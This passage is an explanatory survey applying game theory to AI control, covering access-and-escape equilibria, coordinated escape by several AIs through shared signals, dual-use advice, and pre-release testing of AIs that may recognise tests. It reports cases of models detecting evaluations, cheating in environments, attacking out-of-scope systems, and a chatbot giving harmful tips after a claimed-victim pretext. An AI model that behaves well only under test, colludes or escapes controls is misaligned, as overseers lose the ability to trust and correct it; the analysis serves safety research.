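Broad access and honest work form an equilibrium, because either player would drop from 3 to 2 by switching alone. Restriction and attempted escape form another, because the AI would drop from 1 to 0 by working and the controller would drop from 1 to −2 by giving broad access. In a third, mixed equilibrium, the controller gives broad access half the time, the AI works three quarters of the time, and the controller averages 1.75. The controller therefore gets 3, 1 or 1.75 depending on the equilibrium, and the table doesn't determine which one the players reach. An equilibrium strategy also no longer guarantees the controller that equilibrium's payoff. Broad access is part of the best equilibrium, but it yields −2 if the AI attempts escape, as it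 does in the worst one.

Game theorists have tried to rule out the less plausible equilibria. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, describes two people who are asked in turn to sign a document and earn money only if both sign. Both signing is an equilibrium, but so is neither ever signing, since neither person gains by changing alone. In the equilibrium where neither signs, the second person would refuse even if the first had signed, against their own interest. Game theorists can exclude it by requiring strategies to make sense after every possible sequence of moves. The access game has no earlier move to react to, so this requirement excludes neither of its unmixed equilibria.

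Players that learn from experience may settle on the worse equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán notes that programs which learn independently and with some noise tend to reach the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, roughly the safer one for players unsure of each other, even if another is better for everyone. In the access game, the controller should grant broad access only if it is more than 75% sure that the AI will work, while the AI should work only if it is more than 50% sure of getting broad access. With these thresholds, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which the controller restricts access and the AI tries to escape.

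A small change in the payoffs can leave only the bad equilibrium. If escaping from broad access is worth 4 to the AI instead of 2, escape becomes its better choice whatever the controller does. Salib and Goldstein (2026) think the real situation is at least this bad by default. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they model humans and a misaligned AI in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best to disempower the other regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer peace to conflict. They propose giving AIs some basic legal rights so that the two sides can trade repeatedly, which would give both a reason to keep the peace. But repetition adds a peaceful equilibrium without removing the hostile one, and they accept that catastrophic conflict could still occur.

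*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates how large an AI's losses from fighting must be before peace can be an equilibrium. In one numerical case, the AI earns one unit per step, faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, and values each step at 99% of the one before. Staying under human control is then worth about 50 units to the AI, and a takeover is worth 99 units minus the losses from fighting. Peace can therefore be an equilibrium only if the AI would lose more than about 49 units by fighting. The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that each side knows the other's incentives.

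### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Linear programming solves a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time, but no comparable method is known when the players' goals are not exactly opposed. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for four or more players. Others extended this result to three players, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) extended it to two.

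PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist, for the same reason that a path with a beginning and no branches or loops must have an end. The path may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a fast general way to find its end, though nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems lack fast algorithms. Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that finding an equilibrium cannot be NP-complete because NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes.

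An analyst might accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by switching strategies. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives the best fast method for two players, which limits that gain to about 0.31 when payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1. This is a mathematical advance, but it predicts behaviour only loosely, since a player who could gain 0.3 has good reason to switch. The known guarantees get worse as players are added, with the limit approaching 1, the largest gain possible.

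Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, give evidence that this is unavoidable. Assuming a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, they show that for any fixed margin below 1, there is some number of players for which no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can find an approximate Nash equilibrium within that margin. The original hypothesis is false, but they note that the new 3-SAT algorithms don't directly contradict the PPAD version, which already allows for speedups of the size reported.

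A controller needs to know how good or bad the equilibria can be for it, so finding an arbitrary one is not enough. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) explains that finding the best equilibrium for a given player is NP-hard even in a two-player game written as a payoff table. For games that continue indefinitely, Ummels and Wojtczak found in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2011) that an algorithm that computes an arbitrary equilibrium may return one where all the players lose, even though another exists where they all win.

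They also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such game, whether it has an equilibrium in which a chosen player wins with probability 1. The players in these games take turns and see everything, so the difficulty doesn't come from hidden information. The proof translates a computer program into a game with ten players. Two of them carry out the program step by step. The other eight check that the program's two counters are neither too high nor too low, and can end the game if they would do better by quitting. The required equilibrium exists exactly when the program runs forever, which no algorithm can decide in general.

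Restrictions on the players can make the question decidable. Ummels and Wojtczak show that deciding it takes only polynomial memory if strategies depend only on the current position. Brice shows that in games with rewards at the end, the question becomes NP-complete if all the players judge a strategy by its worst possible result instead of its average.

### Treating everyone else as one hostile team

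Analysts usually avoid these problems by merging all the other players into one opponent whose only aim is to make the controller fail. This produces a two-player zero-sum game with a single value. *Decision Problems for Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2009) lists the complexity of computing that value for several standard objectives, and every case listed is decidable.

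The controller can guarantee itself at least the value, whatever the others want. A strategy that yields at least 1 against every combination of the others' actions also yields at least 1 against the combination they actually choose. The controller doesn't need to know their goals, whether they are rational, or which equilibrium they expect. It also gets at least the value in every equilibrium, because if it were getting less, it could gain by switching to its safe strategy.

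For some systems, treating the environment as an opponent does little harm. Brice gives the example of a hydroelectric dam whose operator could keep the water high and hope for a drought or a request for power. Rain would then cause a flood, so the operator treats the weather as an opponent that will choose rain, and releases the water. This precaution is sensible even though the weather has no goals.

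In the access game, the controller gets the floor of 1 by assuming that the AI will try to escape and restricting its access. If the AI would have worked under broad access, the controller has given up two of a possible three units. With more players, the floor can leave out nearly everything of value. Suppose three AI systems review the work of a fourth, and one honest report is enough to expose a violation. If each reviewer is honest half the time, independently of the others, at least one reports the violation in seven cases out of eight. If all three are on the hostile team, the controller has no guarantee that any of them will report it.

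Researchers who design software automatically from specifications faced the same problem. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) calls success against every possible behaviour a very strong requirement that designers cannot always meet. *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) gives the example of a server and its clients, which do not have opposite interests. In *Rational Synthesis* (2009), Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig instead proposed modelling the other agents as pursuing their own objectives, then looking for strategies that meet the specification and that no agent has a reason to abandon. But the designer must supply those objectives, so a controller that doesn't know an AI's objectives cannot use the method.

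### When several AI systems can coordinate

Several AI systems would not necessarily form a team. Saklakov leaves open whether two misaligned AIs would join forces or compete. Salib and Goldstein point out that AIs that served their owners perfectly would still conflict if their owners did. The hostile-team model covers all these cases by assuming the worst one, but how bad that case is depends on what the team members can share.

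Suppose three AIs can escape only by using the same channel at the same time, and the controller can guard nine of the ten channels. If the AIs share a random signal that the controller cannot see, they can all go to the same randomly chosen channel and succeed one time in ten. Without a signal, they could agree on one channel in advance, but a controller that learned of the agreement would guard that channel. To be safe against a controller that knows how they choose, each must choose at random independently, and all three then pick the open channel one time in a thousand. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) proves that, with m actions for each team member and n players including the adversary, coordination can multiply the payoff the team can guarantee by m to the power n − 2, which is 100 here.

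The controller's own guarantee doesn't improve by the same factor, because the AIs might have agreed on the channel it happens to leave open. By leaving a channel open at random, it can guarantee only that they succeed at most 1/10 of the time, while they can guarantee themselves only 1/1,000. The minimax theorem doesn't close this gap, because players who randomise separately can't be treated as a single player. With a shared signal they can, as *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) explains, and both sides can then guarantee 1/10.

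Communication during play is more dangerous than a signal shared beforehand. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) considers a "spy", a team member that sees the adversary's moves. A spy doesn't help a team that has only a shared signal, but it does help a team whose members can talk as they play. A controller therefore has reason to cut communication between AIs during a run, even if it cannot stop them from agreeing on a plan beforehand.

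### Advice that everyone can read

A third player can also cause difficulty without being hostile. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender, an attacker and an AI adviser that wants to help only the defender. In its motivating example, the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy but listed some when the user claimed to be the likely victim, a claim an attacker can also make.

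The defender and attacker play a zero-sum game that may be too hard for either to solve alone. The attacker can compute anything the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

- The advice always lets the defender work out its best strategy.
- In at least one game, the advice leaves the attacker unable to work out its own best strategy.
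- The adviser cannot tell the two apart, so both get the same advice and everything needed to interpret it.

The proof uses the close connection between the two sides' best strategies. In the two-period inspection game, suppose an adviser announces that the controller should inspect in the first period with probability 1/3. The opponent knows that its best strategy must leave the controller indifferent between inspecting and waiting, so it can solve one simple equation to find its own probability of violating in the first period. Larger games without coincidences among their payoffs lead to larger systems of equations, but these are still easier to solve than the original game.

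Even with this help to the attacker, the defender's best strategy still guarantees at least the value of the game. But the defender loses the chance to do better against an attacker that couldn't have found its own best strategy without help.

A treasure hunt illustrates the loss. The treasure is in one of two places, with equal probability, and the defender and the attacker each search one. If only one of them finds it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0; otherwise each gets 1/2. Without advice, the defender averages 1/2. If the adviser privately tells the defender where to look, the attacker still guesses right half the time, so the defender averages 3/4. If the adviser tells both, both find the treasure and the defender averages 1/2 again.

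Public advice can still be useful if the adviser chooses what to reveal. Mattsson and colleagues construct a game with four equally likely situations. In two of them only the defender's choice matters, and in the other two only the attacker's does. Revealing the situation every time gives the defender an average payoff of 1/2, but revealing it only when the defender can use it raises the average to 3/4. Finding the best rule for what to reveal is NP-hard in general.

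When goals only partly conflict, a well-meaning adviser can make the defender worse off. In another of their games, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker that doesn't know which makes a minor attack, giving the defender a payoff of 2. If the defender is strong and the adviser can prove it, the adviser will, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. But the attacker now takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The adviser could prevent this by committing in advance to say nothing.

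Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that their main theorem covers only a single zero-sum encounter and an adviser with unlimited computing power, whereas real advisers are limited and may learn about a user over many conversations. The trade-off is also trivial if attackers can solve the games unaided, and ruling that out requires an unproven conjecture that some problems in P are harder than computing determinants. Ordinary computers solve zero-sum tables quickly, so the attacker in the main theorem is weak by practical standards. A second version, about dividing defences between two targets, allows any polynomial-time attacker and assumes P ≠ NP instead.

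The most practical solution is to let the adviser tell the players apart. Developers already do this when they give early access to new models only to vetted organisations. An adviser could also encrypt its answer for the defender or ask questions that only a real victim could easily answer. However, an attacker may find it worthwhile to behave like a defender for several rounds.

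## Not knowing what the AI wants, or whether it can recognise a test

A controller that tests an AI before releasing it has much the same problem as the adviser who cannot tell a defender from an attacker, because a well-meaning AI and a hostile one may behave identically throughout the tests. How much the controller can learn from good behaviour in the tests depends on what the hostile AI wants and whether it can recognise a test.

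### Types and pooling

In a game of incomplete information, at least one player doesn't know what another player wants or can do. John Harsanyi showed in the 1960s how to analyse such games. The analyst lists the possible versions of the opponent, called types, and assumes that chance picks one of them before play begins, with known probabilities. The opponent learns which type it is, but the controller doesn't. This method treats ignorance about goals like any other hidden information, but the analyst has to supply the list of types and the probabilities.

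The controller can then revise those probabilities after seeing how the AI behaves, just as it revised its estimate of tampering after an alarm. Suppose an AI is either aligned, meaning that it wants what the controller wants, or misaligned. Passing a test is evidence of alignment only if aligned AIs pass more often than misaligned ones. If both types pass equally often, the result doesn't change the probabilities. Game theorists call this pooling, because the different types behave alike.

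Some Volkswagen diesel cars pooled with clean cars in this way. Their software detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode during them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as a precedent for AI systems that behave well only in tests. The paper adds that an AI can do this without desires or true understanding, as long as it behaves as if it reasoned strategically. In one of its examples, researchers who wanted to avoid fast-replicating digital organisms checked replication rates during particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the others.

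### What a clean record is worth

Kovařík and colleagues work through the example of an AI coding assistant that might misbehave by writing code with a security hole. A company runs it on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses only if it never misbehaves in a test. An aligned AI always complies, while a misaligned one wants to misbehave in real use and doesn't care about the tests for their own sake. Before testing, the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned.

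In the simplest model, a misaligned AI misbehaves on 1% of tasks, whatever the circumstances. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. An aligned AI always passes, so if an AI passes every test, the odds that it is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000. A misaligned AI that passed would cause 100 harms on average.

If a misaligned AI can always tell a test from real use, it can comply in every test and misbehave in all 10,000 uses. An aligned AI and a misaligned one would then both pass every test, so the odds between them stay even no matter how many tests are run. The tests still show that the AI can do at least as much as it did in them, but it may be able to do more.

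In a third model, the AI chooses how often to misbehave but cannot tell tests from use. It has to pick one probability p and apply it to every task. Suppose it values each misbehaviour in real use at 1 and everything else at 0, including the possibility that the company never releases it. Its average payoff is its chance of passing multiplied by the average number of times it then misbehaves:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

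As p rises, the second factor grows at a proportional rate of 1/p and the first shrinks at a proportional rate of 1,000/(1 − p). The payoff peaks where these rates are equal, at p = 1/1,001. The chance of passing is then (1,000/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An AI that passes then causes an average of 10,000/1,001 harms, or about 10.

After a clean record, the controller should now put the chance that the AI is misaligned at 27%, far higher than 1 in 20,000. But the tests still help a lot, because the controller can expect fewer than 2 harms from the whole procedure, averaged over both types, compared with 5,000 if a misaligned AI can always recognise a test.

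The 37% pass rate is sensitive to what the AI wants. It applies to an AI that doesn't care whether it complies in real use or stays unreleased. Under Kovařík and colleagues' general formula, an AI that values each act of compliance in real use at more than 1/1,001 of a misbehaviour does best by never misbehaving. An AI that slightly dislikes complying, valuing each act at −1/100 of a misbehaviour, misbehaves on about 1.1% of tasks and passes only about once in 57,000 attempts. A controller that doesn't know the AI's payoffs to within a fraction of a per cent therefore cannot use the model to predict how often a misaligned AI will pass.

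### Why the AI's forgetting helps the controller

An AI that cannot tell whether it has already been through testing has imperfect recall, meaning that it cannot remember what it did or saw earlier. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that safety testing in simulated environments depends on imperfect recall. Developers don't have to erase the AI's memory if the released copy starts without a record of the tests and real tasks look like test tasks.

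*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a controller that can neither restrict an AI's options nor punish it. The controller can still screen out some misaligned AIs and discipline the behaviour of others by committing to a testing procedure that hides whether a task is real. In the coding example, screening catches 63% of misaligned AIs, and discipline reduces misbehaviours by the rest from 10,000 to about 10.

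Forgetting by the AI helps the controller because it leaves the AI with fewer strategies. For example, an AI can comply in tests and misbehave in use only if it can tell the two apart. The memory wipe in the inspection game worked the same way. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) measures the effect as the ratio between a player's payoff with full memory and its payoff without it. A misaligned coding assistant that remembered its tests would get 10,000, while one that didn't would get about 3.7 on average, so the ratio is about 2,700.

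The same forgetting makes games harder to analyse, since computing a guaranteed payoff without perfect recall is NP-hard. In the inspection game, the average payoff was linear in the inspection probability, so linear programming could handle it. In the testing game, the same p applies to every test, so the payoff is a curve containing p to the power 1,001. A single curve with one peak is easy to maximise, but in a model with many kinds of task, many such probabilities are multiplied together and the payoff can have a great many peaks. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), the hardness persists even in two-player zero-sum games where one player has perfect recall, such as a game between a controller with complete logs and a forgetful AI.

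*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) describes how a lone decision-maker with imperfect recall sometimes needs to randomise, while one with perfect recall never does. The coding example also shows this. The AI gets nothing if it always complies, and nothing if it always misbehaves, because it then fails the first test. It can get a positive average payoff only by choosing at random.

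### When more tests help

If the AI cannot tell tests from use, running ten times as many tests hardly changes its 37% chance of passing. With N tests, the AI does best by misbehaving with probability p = 1/(N + 1) each time. Its chance of passing is then (N/(N + 1))ᴺ, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows. The extra tests do reduce the harm, from about 10 misbehaviours to about 1, because the AI has to misbehave more rarely to have the same chance of release.

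A real AI would probably be able to tell whether it is being tested in some situations but not others. Kovařík and colleagues analyse a model from Chen and colleagues in which each task contains either no sign or an unmistakable sign of whether it is a test or real. In this model, whether more tests help depends on which tasks contain the signs.

When real uses often carry a sign that they are real, a task without one is probably a test. A misaligned AI may then comply on every unmarked task, in which case no amount of testing will reveal whether it is misaligned. When tests often carry a sign that they are tests and real uses don't, an unmarked task is probably real, and a misaligned AI has no better opportunity to wait for. It misbehaves on unmarked tasks, and the controller catches it when one of them turns out to be a test. Running more tests produces more unmarked ones, which gives the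 controller more chances to catch it.

The table applies these models to the coding assistant. The third and fourth rows use invented rates of recognition.

| What a misaligned AI can do | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Average harms if it passes | Effect of running 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves at a fixed 1% rate | 1 in 23,000 | 100 | Almost no chance of passing |
| Chooses its rate, cannot tell tests from use | 37% | 10 | Still 37%, but 1 harm |
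| Recognises 1 real use in 100, and no tests | 100% | 100 | None |
| Recognises all but 1 test in 10,000, and no real uses | 90% | 10,000 | Chance of passing falls to 37% |
| Always tells tests from use | 100% | 10,000 | None |

The third row is uncomfortable for evaluators because testing can fail even when every test is perfectly disguised. With 1,000 such tests, the controller stops catching anything once the AI can recognise more than about one real use in 1,001 with certainty. One remedy that Kovařík and colleagues mention is to restrict the tasks that the released AI may receive, so that they match the tests.

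All of these models assume that the controller recognises any misbehaviour it sees. If some harmful actions look like compliance to the evaluator, no number of tests will expose them. A single failure also does not prove misalignment, because aligned AIs make mistakes. An aligned assistant that made an honest error on one task in 1,001 would have the same 37% chance of a clean record as the misaligned assistant that cannot recognise tests. The two types would then be pooling, even though both would often fail at least one test.

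Kovařík and colleagues describe the models as basic illustrations and warn against treating results about a model as results about reality. If a misaligned AI can do harm that the evaluator doesn't notice, or can sometimes be sure that it is in real use, adding tests won't make the harm as small as anyone likes, though the second row might suggest that it would. Kovařík and colleagues want future models to include the costs of testing and the controller's own payoffs, and to base their assumptions on measurements of actual systems.

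### How often models recognise tests

Researchers have three main ways to measure whether a model recognises a test. They can ask it whether a conversation comes from a test, read the reasoning it writes before answering, or look for signs of recognition in its internal computations.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) directly asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. There were 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The score is how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. An earlier benchmark by Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95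 on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

These scores depend partly on how researchers measure them. Li and colleagues found that the wording of the questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. They also found that which model had written the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed. They treat the score from asking a model directly as an upper bound, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

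A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so its written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it does so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports figures based on written reasoning, some of them from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which are based on the model's internal computations instead. The table lists these figures alongside two results from 2025 that Li and colleagues cite.

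| Model | What the figure counts | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Runs of a scheming test in which the model's reasoning mentions evaluation | Up to a third | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Remarks about evaluation at the end of training | 80% | 20% earlier in training |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo's tests, at the "xhigh" reasoning setting | 41.1% | GPT-5.5: 27.7% |
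| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo's tests, at the maximum setting | 50.6% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Simulated versions of real coding tasks | 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) | Audits in which internal signs of awareness connect to a choice the model makes | 43% | Mythos 5.1: 35% |

The rates are not comparable between rows, but every comparison within a row shows an increase. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that test recognition had risen in Chinese models too, from almost none to nearly the American level within months.

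Laboratories have begun to discount their own test results because models may recognise the tests. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often wrote that it was in a test that the company didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo found little misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra but concluded that this was weak evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because the model recognised tests so often and Apollo had only three days of testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

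These figures don't show which row of the earlier table describes a current model, because that depends on how many real uses the model can identify with near certainty, which an average score doesn't measure. There is some evidence that real use is hard to identify. When Li and colleagues asked six models about real coding sessions, the models labelled them as tests about half the time, though the question itself may have made that answer more likely.

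### From recognising a test to behaving differently

The theory assumes that a misaligned AI behaves differently when it recognises a test. Most models measured so far have changed their behaviour only slightly, if at all. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which compliance differed between settings by more than 1% for only five.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what evaluators fear. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated the wrong purpose. A model can therefore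 do badly in a test because it misread the situation, rather than because of its goals. An analysis with only two types of model, aligned and misaligned, leaves out this possibility.

A newer model seems to respond more strongly to being told it is in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed models in an environment built to tempt them into cheating. Adding a line to the instructions saying that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If the result holds up, an obvious test now makes a model look much better behaved than it is elsewhere.

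If a model can recognise a test, bad results are also harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra attacked systems outside its permitted scope in simulated cybersecurity exercises. In its reasoning, the model often considered whether the environment was simulated, sometimes with good reason. If it attacks only systems it correctly believes are not real, the exercises are weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. The institute was still running experiments to find out whether this was the case.

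### Whether better tests will be enough

Some people expect that AI companies will always be able to make tests that an AI cannot tell from reality, and OpenAI has made progress towards this. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and lets a new model continue them. For GPT-6 Astra's coding tasks, OpenAI showed another model pairs of one real and one simulated session and asked it to pick the real one. The judging model wrongly picked the simulation 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect simulation.

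*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that the controller cannot easily know when its tests are realistic enough. Checking whether a model behaves the same way in tests and in real use requires data from real use, but the tests are meant to decide whether to allow that use. Indirect measures, such as counting mentions of evaluation in a model's reasoning, need the same data to validate them. Kovařík and colleagues expect more capable AI to help build tests but also to get better at recognising them. They consider it an open question which ability will grow faster.

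Others hope that interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, will help. Li and colleagues cite experiments that located signs of test recognition inside a model, and others in which altering such signs changed how safely the model behaved. A controller with such tools might not need to fool the AI. Kovařík and colleagues reply that an interpretability check is also a kind of test, and an advanced AI may know that it is subject to one. They accept that deception may be harder in such a check than in a standard benchmark.

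The opposite objection is that testing will stop working for systems far more capable than people, and that research on better tests creates a false sense of safety in the meantime. A more capable AI might pick up more clues about whether it is being tested, which would move it towards the bottom row of the table. Kovařík and colleagues take this possibility seriously but think the evidence for it is far from conclusive. They also recommend combining tests with methods that don't rely on observed behaviour, such as limiting what an AI can do through formal verification (mathematical proof about software).

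## An opponent stronger than the analyst

Tests show only what an AI has done, whereas a proof can cover everything it might do. According to a common argument, though, no analyst can prove that an AI more capable than the analyst is safely contained:

1. To show that an AI cannot escape, the analyst must rule out every strategy open to it, including its best one.
2. An AI stronger than the analyst can find strategies that the analyst cannot find.
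3. The analyst therefore cannot rule out all of the AI's strategies.

The conclusion follows only if the analyst cannot rule out a strategy without first finding it. That is true of some games, but in others a weak player can prove that no opponent, however clever, can do better than a draw.

### Strategies nobody can foresee

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an AI cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or sharply predict what it can and cannot do. An AI may be uncontainable in one domain and not in another. For example, a chess novice cannot imagine everything a top chess program might play, but knows that the program won't knock over the board.

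When an AI's moves surprise people, the usual cause is its superior intelligence. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict the move Deep Blue would make could play at least as well by making that move. So a weaker player cannot predict a stronger one's moves exactly, though the weaker player can often predict who will win. An AI can also surprise people who are more capable than it is by searching parts of a rich domain (one too large and irregular to search completely) that people find hard to explore.

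In the strong form of uncontainability, the AI knows facts that people don't, so they wouldn't recognise its winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century. That person might understand a plan to cool a house with river water, but would have no reason to think the machine in the sketch would work. Reading every plan before approving it would therefore not keep a controller safe. If the controller rejected every plan it didn't fully understand, it would lose useful ones like the air conditioner, and it might still approve a harmful plan whose steps all look ordinary.

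### Proofs that need no prediction

In the game Counting-to-21, two players take turns adding one, two, three or four to a count, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who reaches 16 is sure to win, because the opponent can then get only to 17, 18, 19 or 20, and the player can reach 21 from any of them. In the same way, a player who reaches 11 can always get to 16, one who reaches 6 can get to 11, and one who reaches 1 can get to 6. The first player should therefore say "1" and then answer each move so that the two moves add up to five.

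A child who knows this rule and goes first will beat any opponent. The opponent has only four possible moves each turn, so the child can answer any of them without guessing what a brilliant opponent would think of. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs that play this game. More capable models generally wrote better programs until they discovered the optimal strategy, after which extra ability made no difference.

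Tic-tac-toe has a similar ceiling, since even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Much larger games have this ceiling too. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The proof took dozens of computers and 18 years, according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*. The Associated Press (2007) quoted the researchers as writing that their program "can achieve at least a draw against any opponent". *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) found that Othello, which has about 10²⁸ possible positions, is also a draw under perfect play.

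These proofs are much smaller than the games they cover, because the prover has to consider every move by the opponent but only one reply to each. If two players each have ten options on each of ten turns, there are 10²⁰ possible courses of play. Once one player fixes a strategy that doesn't use chance, only 10¹⁰ remain to be checked. The analyst can also get help finding the strategy. Nobody could have worked out the checkers strategy by hand, but Schaeffer published the proof for others to verify.

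The controller's randomised strategy in the inspection game gives a guarantee of the same kind, but the guarantee can never be better than the value of the game, which may be terrible for the controller. It also covers only the moves in the rules. Yudkowsky points out that a tic-tac-toe program might turn some of its transistors into a radio, get onto the Internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, which no analysis of a three-by-three board would include.

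The argument about stronger opponents therefore applies to games in which nobody can compute or check a good enough strategy for the controller. The strategy need not be perfect, since the controller may need only a little less than the value of the game. But in many games, nobody can find even a strategy that good. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes optimal play as intractable, meaning that finding it would take too much computation. In such games both sides have to rely on skill, so it matters how much of an advantage greater skill gives.

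### What skill can overcome

Chess players can measure a gap in skill by having the stronger player start without some pieces. The community around Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, runs special versions that play people online at such odds. The humans start with an advantage that two strong players would normally consider decisive. When they lose, it is because they cannot work out how to use that advantage. A controller could have the same difficulty with its own advantages, such as good logs, isolated hardware and an off switch.

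Training specifically for odds made a large difference. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara won a match at knight odds against a version that used an ordinary Leela network. In December, Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, lost to a version whose network was trained for odds play, as Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) recounts. The table gives these results and some later ones, counting a win as one point and a draw as half.

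| Pieces Leela gave up | Human side | Time limits | Human points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Fast | 7 out of 10 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Fast | 4.5 out of 14 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 2 out of 16 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 4.5 out of 14 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 2025 | Mostly blitz | 14.5 out of 59 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 9 out of 31 |
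| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 20 out of 34 |

Nakamura's scores come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a forum post by Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the programs. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the public challenge that included Xiong's match. Titled players played more than 400 games at those time limits, and only Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won more games than he lost.

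Time to think helps the human a great deal. Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead makes a player a ten-to-one favourite. The Jerusalem players averaged 2166, far below the grandmasters' 2714, but scored slightly better at the same odds because they had longer to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that, in games of that length, a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook and a player rated about 2600 with an extra knight. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes an update in which Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, was leading the program 4–3 at knight odds, with an hour per game and one game left.

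Even with plenty of time, the humans had to play very well to win. Nobody in Jerusalem won with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. The score is based on a stronger program's evaluation of a player's moves. Leela kept its positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something, and the humans who won did so by simplifying into endgames they knew how to win.

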